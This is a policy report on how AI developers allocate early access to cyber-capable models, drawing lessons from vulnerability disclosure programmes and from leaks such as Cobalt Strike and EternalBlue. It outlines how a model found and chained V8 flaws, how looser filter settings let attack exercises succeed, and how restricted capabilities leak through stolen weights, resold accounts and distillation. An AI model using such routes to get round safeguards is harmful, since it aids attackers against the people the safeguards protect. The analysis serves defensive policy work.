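# How to allocate early access to dual-use AI models for security research

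## What is being allocated, and why it is scarce

Since early 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI models have given some of those models to selected security teams before releasing them to the public, and in at least one case instead of releasing them. They do so because the models have become good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software or hardware that let someone do what the owner did not permit) and at writing exploits (code or procedures that use those flaws). A hospital's security team could use such a model to find and close flaws in its systems, but a criminal gang could use it to find the same flaws, which is why people in the field call it dual-use. Early access means letting certain people or organisations, called recipients, use a dual-use model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, before or instead of general release.

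The practice became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days (vulnerabilities the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed) within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the error. These are a company's claims about its own product, but they can be checked, since Anthropic reports that the makers of both programs have patched the flaws.

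### One flaw, from discovery to installation

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a flaw that helps show what such a model changes. The flaw was in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. To make pages fast, V8 compiles their code while they run and leaves out safety checks that look unnecessary. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model OpenAI trained for security work, found a case where the compiler left out a necessary check, so that an undefined value came out as a very large number. If the page's code then used that number to pick an item from a list, the compiler could treat the number as lying inside the list when it did not, and an attacker could read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else. Up to this point, defenders and attackers do the same work, and the model helps both equally.

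The next step is to write a working exploit. The compiler flaw alone confined an attacker to V8's heap sandbox, an isolated region of memory, but the model found a second flaw that allowed an escape. Attackers need a working exploit to carry out an attack. Defenders often need one too, to prove that the flaw is real and judge how urgently to fix it. So the model also helps both sides at this step, though it helps attackers more.

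After that, defenders have to report the flaw and get it patched, steps an attacker has no use for. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them to Google under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling a product's maker about a flaw privately and publishing after a fix or a deadline. Google then fixed the compiler flaw (CVE-2026-15903). A model can speed up both reporting and patching, but the help is uneven so far. On OpenAI's own test of finding and writing up vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model it derives from, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) claims that Google's tools cut the work of fixing a flaw from weeks to minutes. That is a vendor's figure, and it covers writing and testing the patch, which is only part of the delay.

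A patch protects a machine only once it is installed. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS, the software that runs MikroTik's routers. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that MikroTik released fixes and that CERT Polska confirmed they stopped the attacks it had observed. Each network operator then had to install them. A model probably helps defenders least at this stage, but it can help attackers a good deal, because a published fix reveals where the flaw was. ExploitGym, one of the tests OpenAI runs on its cyber models, measures the skill such attackers need, which is turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit.

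An attacker can attack as soon as the exploit works, while a defender still has to report the vulnerability, patch it and install the patch, and depends on other organisations for much of that work. If a model speeds up discovery and exploitation by the same factor for everyone, the attacker has the advantage unless the defender starts sooner. This is the main argument for giving defenders a head start, meaning the time between their first use of a capability and attackers' first use of a comparable one.

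### Safeguards, weights and hosted access

Developers have to allocate access because they mostly can't tell a defender's request from an attacker's. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may be about to patch the code, or may have taken it from a company they intend to rob. As safeguards, developers train the model to refuse requests that look harmful and run automatic filters, called classifiers, that flag or block what the training misses. Both also stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

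A "version with fewer safeguards" can be a differently trained model or the same model behind looser filters, and someone judging a programme should ask which it is. Tests that two developers ran on their own models show that either difference can matter a great deal. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with them off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Nearly all the refusals therefore came from training, and the filters made little difference to these requests. In Anthropic's test, the filters made a large difference. Anthropic ran one model, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten multistage attack exercises, five times each, and varied only the filter settings. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber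 restrictions for verified defenders*, the public settings blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt, the settings for ordinary defenders let 4 succeed, and the settings for professional attack testers let 34 succeed.

Safeguards only hold while the developer controls the machine running the model. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The main programmes keep the weights from recipients by giving hosted access, in which the model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers and recipients send requests to it. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists four such routes to Mythos Preview: Anthropic's own interface and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Approved OpenAI customers call a model named "gpt-daybreak-red-latest",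 which OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* explains is an alias for whichever advanced cyber model the company currently offers under that name. Recipients therefore have permission to use a model, and the developer can monitor their use and withdraw that permission. Anthropic reserves the right to do so in the rules of its *Cyber Verification Program*.

### Four things under one name

Developers give out four things as early access: the model itself, a version with fewer safeguards, time with the model before others have it, and computing credits. Developers often bundle these, but they are scarce for different reasons.

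Access to the model itself is scarce because its developer chooses to limit it. With enough machines, serving one more recipient takes nothing from the others. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and over 40 further organisations, and it could have chosen more or fewer. It can also share the model's output without giving users direct access to the model. Since August 2026, business customers of its scanning product, Claude Security, have been able to run Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on their own code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only such outputs. That seems right, though an attacker would still want to steal a detailed list of unpatched flaws.

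Access to a model with fewer safeguards is also scarce by choice, and more obviously so, because the public may already have the same model with the safeguards on. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as a way to make its Mythos-class model broadly available while blocking dual-use cyber work. Approval lifts those blocks for a defender and changes nothing else. Restricting access does create a real shortage of time among the people who check applicants. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its middle tier within two weeks and warns that high demand is slowing reviews.

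Time is scarce because a developer chooses when a head start begins but has little control over when it ends. A rival may release something comparable, someone may publish capable weights, or a thief may steal the model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expected a long head start. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that there would soon be many cyber-capable models from different providers, including open-weight ones. A draft Anthropic post, accidentally made public in March and quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, described "an upcoming wave of models" that would outpace defenders. Honest recipients do not use up one another's head start, although each one is another place from which the model or its findings could leak. A developer cannot make up the lost time for recipients who get access late. If the lead lasts six months, a water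 utility that gets access at the end of the fifth month has one month left.

Computing credits are scarce in the way money is. Once their free credits ran out, Mythos Preview participants paid $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. NATO's communications agency, working with OpenAI's models, has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. At the lower of Mythos Preview's two prices, that volume would cost $7.5 million a month, and one such user would exhaust Anthropic's $100 million commitment in just over a year. The comparison is rough, as the two companies' prices differ and large customers may pay less than the list price, but it shows why access without credits may be of little use to a volunteer who maintains free software. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the sum OpenAI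 offered grew from $10 million in February 2026 to $1 billion by September.

An allocator can justify refusing a request for credits on the grounds that someone else needs them more. That reason rarely applies to requests for the model itself or for looser safeguards, because refusing them saves little for anyone else. Those refusals make sense only if the added risk of misuse or leakage would outweigh the value of the applicant's defensive work.

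### The main programmes

- February 2026: OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that ties freer use of its models for security work to identity checks.
- April 2026: Anthropic launches Project Glasswing and gives Mythos Preview to selected companies and maintainers of critical software.
- April 2026: OpenAI adds tiers to Trusted Access and offers the highest of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported.
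- July 2026: Google DeepMind (2026) announces a limited pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners.
- August 2026: OpenAI divides its Daybreak programme into Daybreak Blue (general models without the system-level filters) and Daybreak Red (purpose-trained cyber models).
- September 2026: Google launches the Fairwind Program with more than 650 partners.
- October 2026: Fairwind's defenders are first in line for Gemini 4 Argon, without its cyber guardrails, while the public waits, according to Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*.
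- October 2026: Anthropic merges Glasswing into a three-tier Cyber Verification Program, which it describes in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).
- November 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported, with the rest of Daybreak Red to follow.

Anthropic first limited access to a closed list of organisations, while OpenAI opened it to many through identity checks. By October 2026 both were running access tiers, each with its own entry requirements and blocked activities.

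### The decisions, in order

Someone who runs such a programme faces six decisions. Each depends to some extent on the ones before it.

1. Whether to hold the model back at all, and until what date or event. If safeguards make a public version safe enough, only the version without them needs allocating.
2. Which of the four things to hand out. Many applicants need less than they ask for, and OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders.
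3. Who receives it, and in what order, given that those who come late get a shorter head start.
4. Who makes these choices. In principle this should come first, but the developer has the model before outsiders know that it exists, so in practice it has usually made some of the choices already. Anthropic now reviews applicants for its top tier together with the US government, and in April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work of this kind.
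5. On what terms recipients may use the model, how closely the developer watches them, and what would lead it to withdraw access.
6. What recipients owe in return: whom they tell about the flaws they find, how quickly, and how much of what they learn they share with defenders who were not admitted.

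## What vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties teach about who is told first

Security researchers were arguing about whom to tell about a vulnerability long before AI models could find one. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, recalls that when there were no rules, researchers sometimes published flaws at once on mailing lists such as BugTraq, companies sometimes denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered the consequences. The disclosure customs that have developed since then are the nearest precedent for allocating early access to dual-use models, so both their requirements and their failures are relevant here.

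### Deadlines between a finder and a maker

In the simplest case of coordinated disclosure, one researcher reports a flaw to one company, and both keep it secret for an agreed period, known as an embargo, while the company prepares a fix. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, mainly covers how the company should receive reports and publish warnings.

Some companies do nothing with a report, so researchers usually set a deadline after which the flaw will be made public. The Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which is based at Carnegie Mellon University and has passed reports between researchers and makers since the late 1980s, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days in widely used products, allows 90 days. Publishing an unfixed flaw hurts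 the product's users at least as much as its maker, but Google seldom has to do it. Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy* quoted the company as saying that makers met the 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported. That is Google's own count, and nobody knows how quickly the same makers would have fixed the flaws without a deadline.

Google has changed when it publishes vulnerabilities more than once, mostly to give users time to install fixes. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days even when a fix came early. In 2021 it switched to giving the maker 90 days to produce a fix and users a further 30 to install it, as The Record reported in *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021).

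In July 2025 Project Zero announced that it would begin publishing the maker's name, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but nothing that would help anyone find the flaw (Willis, 2025). It wanted to alert companies further down the supply chain, which often have to build a fix into their own products before users can get it. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) shows that a team can publish the timetable for a flaw without revealing the flaw itself. Its early entries include two flaws in Microsoft Windows, reported on 17 July with a deadline of 15 October.

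Anthropic sets a similar deadline for the flaws its models find. It publishes them after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner.

### One flaw in many products

A flaw in a shared component is harder to handle because dozens of companies may have built that component into their products. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who respond to attacks, addresses this case in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). The guidelines call only for a "reasonable" embargo and set no maximum. They mostly cover who needs to be told and how those parties should keep in touch.

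Telling too few people about a flaw can leave other products vulnerable for years. Httpoxy, a flaw in how many web servers pass requests to other programs, was first found in 2001. Researchers rediscovered it many times, but nobody checked whether other makers' software had the same problem until 2016, after someone found an exploit in use. The flaw then received 14 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. Telling makers at different times is also risky, because the first to publish a fix may reveal the same flaw in its competitors' products. FIRST suggests using a coordinator to find the affected makers and agree on dates with them, and choosing a single lead if there are several coordinators.

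Some defenders can be protected without being told about a vulnerability. The makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed a bug in June 2015 but didn't realise until May 2016 that it was a vulnerability. Companies that had installed the whole routine update were protected from it eleven months before those that installed only the labelled security fixes. Other defenders only need to know that a fix is coming. In April 2016 the OpenSSL team announced five days ahead that it would fix several serious flaws, without describing them, so companies could arrange to have staff ready. FIRST describes such notices as common when a flaw affects so many makers that they would struggle to keep it quiet.

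### The Linux distributions' list

The linux-distros mailing list probably has the most detailed public rules for choosing who is told about a vulnerability first. It is a private list for organisations that package the Linux operating system for users. Openwall, a security project, hosts it along with a second list that adds four makers of related systems. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* listed 21 members of the Linux list in May 2025, so a report could reach at most 25 organisations. They ranged from Amazon and Microsoft to volunteer projects such as Debian.

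Admission depends largely on whether early notice would make an applicant's users safer. The applicant must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of shipping fixes within 10 days of a flaw's publication. Openwall reasons that a week or two of warning does little for users of a distribution that is slow to ship fixes. A distribution that only rebuilds another's work has to show that early notice would let it ship sooner. Someone the community already knows must vouch for at least one of the people who will read the messages. Applicants make their case in public. When the distribution Qlustar applied, a reviewer on the oss-sec mailing list found the request "not unreasonable" but doubted that its users would gain much.

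Members of the list may use what they read only to fix the flaw for their users. They may not tell customers or colleagues elsewhere in the same company, and except in rare, extreme cases they may not even protect their own servers early. A member that leaks must tell the list immediately, investigate, and report how far the information spread. Members also share the work of running the list. For example, Ubuntu leads the review of patches and Amazon watches public channels for leaks. When the embargo ends, whoever reported the flaw must publish enough detail for non-members to fix it. They may withhold a working exploit for longer, with a suggested limit of 30 days.

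The embargo lasts at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers less than seven. The limit has been hard to keep to. Openwall (2012) extended it to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication would fall early in a working week. Openwall (2014) had to ask for a volunteer to check that every report got a date within the maximum. Openwall has since dropped the weekend allowance, and in April 2026 it still had a flat limit of 14 days.

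That spring the arrangement failed twice. The security firm Theori used an AI tool to find a flaw it called Copy Fail, which let any user of a Linux machine take full control of it. Theori reported it on 23 March to the security team for the kernel, the core of Linux, and the fix went in on 1 April. But according to Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit*, no report went to linux-distros. When an exploit came out around the end of April, the distributions were still sending updates to users. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* explains that the kernel team concentrates on fixing bugs and leaves coordination between distributions to others. A finder therefore has to make two reports, in the right order.

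The distributions did learn of the next flaw, Dirty Frag. Hyunwoo Kim reported it on 30 April under an embargo that was to last until 12 May. On 7 May a developer who didn't know about the embargo spotted the problem in a public code change and published it. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," the developer said in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Kim then released the details at the distributions' request, before patches were ready. Microsoft soon saw a small number of attacks that may have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

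Flaws can also become public too early by mistake. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to the makers of the affected products, apparently sent several unpatched kernel flaws to a public mailing list by accident, according to Root.cz's *Zero Day Initiative omylem zveřejnil nezáplatované chyby jádra v LKML*.

### Heartbleed, Meltdown and Spectre

Without a standing list of whom to notify, who hears early tends to depend on whom the finder knows. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. A Google researcher reported it to the OpenSSL team on 1 April 2014, and it became public on 7 April. Google had fixed its own servers by then. Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many large sites, were among a handful of other organisations that heard early, but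 Amazon and Yahoo were not. The OpenSSL team had meant to wait slightly longer, but the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the same flaw within days, and the team took the second report as a sign that the flaw wouldn't stay secret.

Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the design of processors, let one program read memory that belonged to another. Chip makers, operating-system makers and cloud providers all had to work on the fixes, so the embargo was far longer than the usual 90 days. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the companies agreed to wait until 9 January 2018 to publish. The largest operating-system makers and cloud providers were eventually told before publication, but many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws when the public did. Outsiders worked out much of what was wrong from changes to Linux's public code, and press reports forced publication on 3 January,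 about seven months after Project Zero first reported the flaws.

Intel did not tell the US government's computer emergency team about the flaws before they became public. It later told members of Congress that it had not thought it necessary to warn the authorities because it had seen no sign of attacks using the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned some large customers early, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government learned of the flaws this way. But Intel's choice of customers, made for commercial and technical reasons, also affected which governments might hear first.

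### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, Microsoft has given makers of security software early notice of vulnerabilities through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on one Tuesday a month, and attackers study them to write exploits. When the programme launched, Microsoft's *Security through Collaboration* argued that exploits were appearing much faster than before and that makers of security software needed extra time. These companies cannot fix Windows, but they write rules that let their products block attacks on it until customers install the fix.

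To join, a company must sell products that protect Microsoft's customers, sign a non-disclosure agreement, show that it can keep the data safe and declare any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties. It must not make or sell attack tools, and Microsoft counts penetration-testing tools, which simulate attacks with the target's consent, among them. Each partner reports after 10 days on how useful the data was, and after 30 days on which flaws it covered. Those that fall short face suspension or expulsion. Microsoft lists its partners in public, and there are dozens, but it decides on membership "in its sole discretion". How much warning a partner gets depends on its tier:

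| Tier | Notice before the monthly release | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Partners with a legal or policy duty to disclose vulnerabilities |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners without such a duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners that share data on threats |
| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

(Microsoft is inconsistent about newcomers: in one place all of them start at six hours, in another only those with a duty to disclose.)

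The programme had a serious leak in March 2012. Exploit code for a Windows flaw became public, and Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) acknowledged that it appeared to match details the company had sent to its partners. According to SecurityWeek, the code contained markers that Microsoft's response centre used, which confirmed that it had come from Microsoft's side rather than from the other organisation that had handled the flaw. Two months later, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that the company had removed Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese partner, from the programme for breaching its non-disclosure agreement.

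The 2025 case is less clear. Attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, in the days before the patches came out. Lawfare points out that the same thing had happened in 2021 with Exchange, Microsoft's email server. Both times, groups based in China exploited flaws that Microsoft had disclosed to its partners, and Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked them. The attacks reached hundreds of thousands of Exchange servers and probably tens of thousands of SharePoint servers. The timing is consistent with a leak, but also with someone else finding the flaws independently or stealing the information from another source. A Microsoft spokesman quoted in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) said there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

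Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Microsoft cut back early access to vulnerability details for partners in countries that make companies report vulnerabilities to the government. These partners included at least a dozen Chinese members, which had been getting details at least 24 hours in advance. Under the current rules, such partners get general information six hours in advance and no exploit code.

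In 2012 Microsoft punished a partner for its own conduct, while in 2025 it restricted partners because of what their governments could make them do. The new rule requires no proof of guilt and can take effect before a leak, but it also restricts honest companies and leaves their customers with less protection. It also doesn't address a concern experts raised in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), that some Chinese security companies are willing to take part in offensive hacking themselves. Microsoft kept many of its Chinese partners, and its list in June 2026 still included Alibaba and Baidu.

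### What bounties add

A bug bounty is a standing offer of payment and legal permission to people who report vulnerabilities within a stated scope. Participants get permission to look for undisclosed vulnerabilities rather than being told about them, so in some ways a bounty is closer to early access to a model than an embargo is.

The scope defines which systems people may test and how. A company might open its website to testing but put its customers' accounts and its employees' email off limits. Legal safe harbour is the company's promise not to take legal action against anyone who stays within the scope and acts in good faith. This promise matters because testing someone else's system without permission is a crime in many countries. FIRST lists safe harbour among the incentives that encourage people to report privately, and warns that legal pressure, real or perceived, discourages useful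 research. The promise covers only what the company has authority over, so a tester who strays into a supplier's system may have no protection.

Many companies also run private bounties, which are open only by invitation. Platforms that manage them, such as HackerOne, choose whom to invite partly by track record. Valid reports raise a researcher's standing, and worthless ones lower it. Newcomers can build a record in public bounties, where the company risks little by letting anyone try. An allocator could use these records to vet applicants with little extra work, since researchers build them by doing work they wanted to do anyway. The records are better evidence of skill than of character, because a criminal could file valid reports for a year to gain access. They also do little to help a hospital's security team qualify, since the team may have defended its network well without ever reporting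 a flaw.

The company running a bug bounty keeps control of it throughout. Microsoft, for example, reserves the right to disqualify any participant. It requires reports to stay confidential until it has fixed the flaw, and generally recommends waiting at least 30 more days before discussing them in public.

### When a government is the finder

Intelligence agencies also find vulnerabilities, and may want to use them for spying. The United States government decides what to do with them through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a 2017 White House charter, an agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board drawn from several departments. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against the danger to everyone who uses the product. The government then either tells the maker or keeps the flaw for its own use and reconsiders later. Of the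 procedures in this section, this is the only one in which the maker may never be told. The board includes people with opposed interests, which a company deciding alone can't easily arrange, but the public sees little of its reasoning.

### Testing the analogy

Aspen Digital's paper uses the history of vulnerability disclosure to argue for "Responsible Advanced Access", a set of public rules on who gets AI models early. Whether such rules can be based on disclosure depends on how many of its assumptions still hold when the danger is an AI model's skill rather than a single fact, such as the details of one vulnerability.

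Vulnerability disclosure is based on the assumption that somebody owns the flaw and can fix it, so people mostly agree on whom to tell first and argue about the deadline. A model's ability to find flaws has no owner who can fix it. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Each project's maintainers can fix the flaws in their own code, but they can't do anything about the model's ability to find them.

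An AI developer is somewhat like a software owner whose fix is to add safeguards, since a model that refuses to write exploits is less dangerous. But installing a Chrome patch has almost no downside for users, while safeguards also block some of defenders' useful work. Google's patch also removes the flaw from every updated copy of Chrome, whereas one developer's safeguards have no effect on a rival's model.

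Disclosure also relies on the secret losing its value. Once most users have installed the fix, an attacker gains little from knowing about the flaw, and other researchers can learn from it, so every embargo can end in publication. A model keeps its value after each fix because it can find other flaws, including in code that hasn't been written yet. The nearest equivalent to a fix is for defenders to find and fix the flaws the model can detect before attackers can use it. Mozilla partly did this when it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. An attacker who later used the same model on that code would presumably find less. But Mozilla has a security team and was working on a single product. Most software has no security team, and nobody can say when enough flaws would be fixed across the world's code.

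A third premise is that recipients need the secret for one narrow task. Linux distributions may use what they learn to prepare a fix and for almost nothing else, which makes their terms strict and clear. A model has thousands of legitimate uses, some of them on other people's code, so its terms can't limit recipients to a single fix. They have to be more like the scope of a bug bounty, with lists of permitted targets and forbidden methods.

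Who should be told first also depends on whether outsiders might already know. Even in vulnerability disclosure, it is becoming less safe to assume they don't. Linux kernel documentation now tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI help as public. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that several researchers tend to find such a bug within a single day, so an embargo would only delay the fix. Reporters therefore send the fix to public lists immediately and give the steps that trigger the bug only to the maintainers. For AI models, a rival developer with a comparable model is like a second researcher who finds the same bug. The rival takes months rather than hours to get there, but the developer withholding its model has just as little control over when that happens.

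In one respect, a model is easier to control than a vulnerability. Microsoft could expel Hangzhou DPTech, but it could not take back what the company, or anyone who had read the leaked code, already knew. A developer that hosts its model can cut off a recipient the same day. The recipient keeps any flaws it has already found but can no longer use the model to find more. The developer has this control only as long as nobody copies the weights.

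### Which norms carry over

The flaws that recipients find with a model are ordinary vulnerabilities, with owners and fixes, and the customs of disclosure apply to them in full. For access to the model itself, several norms don't depend on there being a fix, and there seems to be no good reason to drop them:

- Publish the entry criteria, and let outsiders see the reasons for a decision, as linux-distros does.
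- Ask whether early access would make people safer, and look for a record of shipping fixes quickly. An applicant that can't act on findings gains little from having them early.
- Start people on limited permissions and let a good record earn them more, as MAPP and private bounties do.
- Before admitting anyone, ask whether a law or contract obliges them to pass on what they learn.
- Mark what each recipient gets, so that a leak can lead back to its source.
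- Expect members to report back, share the work and own up to leaks.
- Give people outside the circle enough to protect themselves, and tell them early that something is coming if the details must wait.
- Decide beforehand what to do if the secret gets out early.

The 90-day disclosure deadline doesn't carry over to early model access, at least in its usual form. It puts pressure on a software maker because the maker can avoid publication by producing a fix. Recipients of a model can't prevent its release by working faster, so a release date wouldn't put pressure on any one of them. A developer may still want to announce a date, but would have to base it on something else, such as what rivals are likely to release.

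The practice of telling only the affected parties first does not carry over well to AI models, because nearly every organisation that runs software is affected. The linux-distros mailing list can work with 21 members because only a limited number of organisations package Linux. If the test for early access to a model is also who could use the warning, far more applicants will qualify than a developer can check, so the developer has to rank applicants as well as decide who is eligible.

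MAPP's ban on companies that make attack tools doesn't suit early model access either. The ban works for Microsoft because nobody needs a penetration-testing tool to write a detection rule. But penetration testers are among the most obvious recipients of a model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic has separate, looser settings for them. An allocator that copied the ban would exclude the people with the best use for the model, and one that dropped it would need another way to distinguish penetration testers from attackers.

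## How copying changes the problem

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. An AI model comes close, since Debian's security team can run it on Debian's code while Mozilla's team runs it on Firefox.

Leicht takes the opposite view in *Cut Off*, calling access to the most capable models "a zero-sum game" because every request takes machine time and the leading developers keep running short of machines. He is right that running a model uses scarce computing power, even though copying its weights does not. But the shortage depends on how much recipients use the model, which a developer can manage with prices and quotas. One agency that sends billions of tokens a day uses more computing power than a hundred small teams that send a few thousand each. Scarce computing power is therefore a good reason to limit usage, but a weak reason to limit the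 number of recipients.

Apart from the staff time needed to check an applicant, the main drawback of adding a recipient is the risk of a leak. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt name three ways in which criminals or foreign governments could obtain a restricted capability: they could steal the weights, gain unauthorised access to the hosted model, or train their own model on its answers. Other outputs, such as exploits and lists of flaws, can leak too. How much a leak matters depends largely on whether anyone can undo it, which differs between weights, working access and outputs.

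### Stolen weights and cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Nobody can undo a leak of model weights, because the thief can copy them. Even if the police found the thief and seized the machines, one surviving copy would be enough to run the model or make more copies. The thief can also strip out the model's safeguards. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described the safeguards on downloadable models as "effectively meaningless", and the same would be true of safeguards on a stolen model.

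The closest precedent is probably Cobalt Strike, a program that penetration testers use to imitate an attacker who has already broken into a network. Its maker, Fortra, vets buyers, but each buyer runs the program on its own machines. Criminals have used cracked copies, which work without a valid licence, since the mid-2010s. According to the UK's National Crime Agency, they download them from illegal marketplaces, and the training guides and videos that come with the legal version let people with little skill or money put them to use. Microsoft linked the ransomware that cracked copies helped to spread to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. (Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.)

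Google's researchers collected 34 cracked versions of Cobalt Strike, all they could find. Greg Sinclair, a Google engineer, said in Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers* that these copies were "just as powerful as their retail cousins" but hard to upgrade without a licence. Security Affairs reported that most were at least one release behind. Google could therefore publish detection rules that flagged the old versions without affecting paying customers.

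Even a large, well-organised effort has been slow to remove the copies, and after ten years some remain. From 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and a healthcare security association used a court order to notify internet providers and national response teams, who helped take the servers offline, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. In June 2024 police forces from several countries, led by the National Crime Agency, targeted 690 installations in one week and took down 593. In 2025 Fortra, which makes the tool, said the number of unauthorised copies that people could see had fallen by 80% over two years. Help Net Security reported that some attackers had already moved to similar tools.

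Stolen weights would probably be harder to track down than stolen copies of Cobalt Strike. Cobalt Strike controls infected machines through a server, so investigators can look for that server and ask the company hosting it to shut it down. A thief could run a stolen model on private machines that investigators can't see. A stolen model would also stay useful for longer, since an old model can still find flaws in new code. But a developer that offers hosted access starts from a better position than Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, which had to give every customer a working program.

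### Stolen and shared accounts

Working access usually requires an account or a key, which is a string of characters that a customer's program sends with each request. An employee can lend it to a friend, a reseller can sell it, or a thief can steal it from a badly protected laptop. The developer can stop this kind of leak by disabling the account, as it would for an expelled recipient, but only once it notices the leak.

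Disabling accounts works less well when attackers can easily open new ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies that resell access to its models through large networks of fraudulent accounts, one of which ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic sells those models widely, and an attacker would struggle to open thousands of accounts in a programme whose staff check each applicant. But the attacker might need only one account, and Anthropic lists programmes for security researchers, along with accounts for education and start-ups, among the routes that fraudsters most often exploited.

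### Exploits, lists of flaws and EternalBlue

If a recipient loses an exploit or a list of unfixed flaws, the developer can't get it back, but it becomes worthless once users have installed the fixes. Users can take a long time to do this, as the history of EternalBlue shows.

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the worst of the flaws fixed in that update let an attacker run code on a server by sending it specially crafted messages. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used EternalBlue for more than five years. Former employees said in Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out* that some NSA officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only in early 2017, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew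 about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017).

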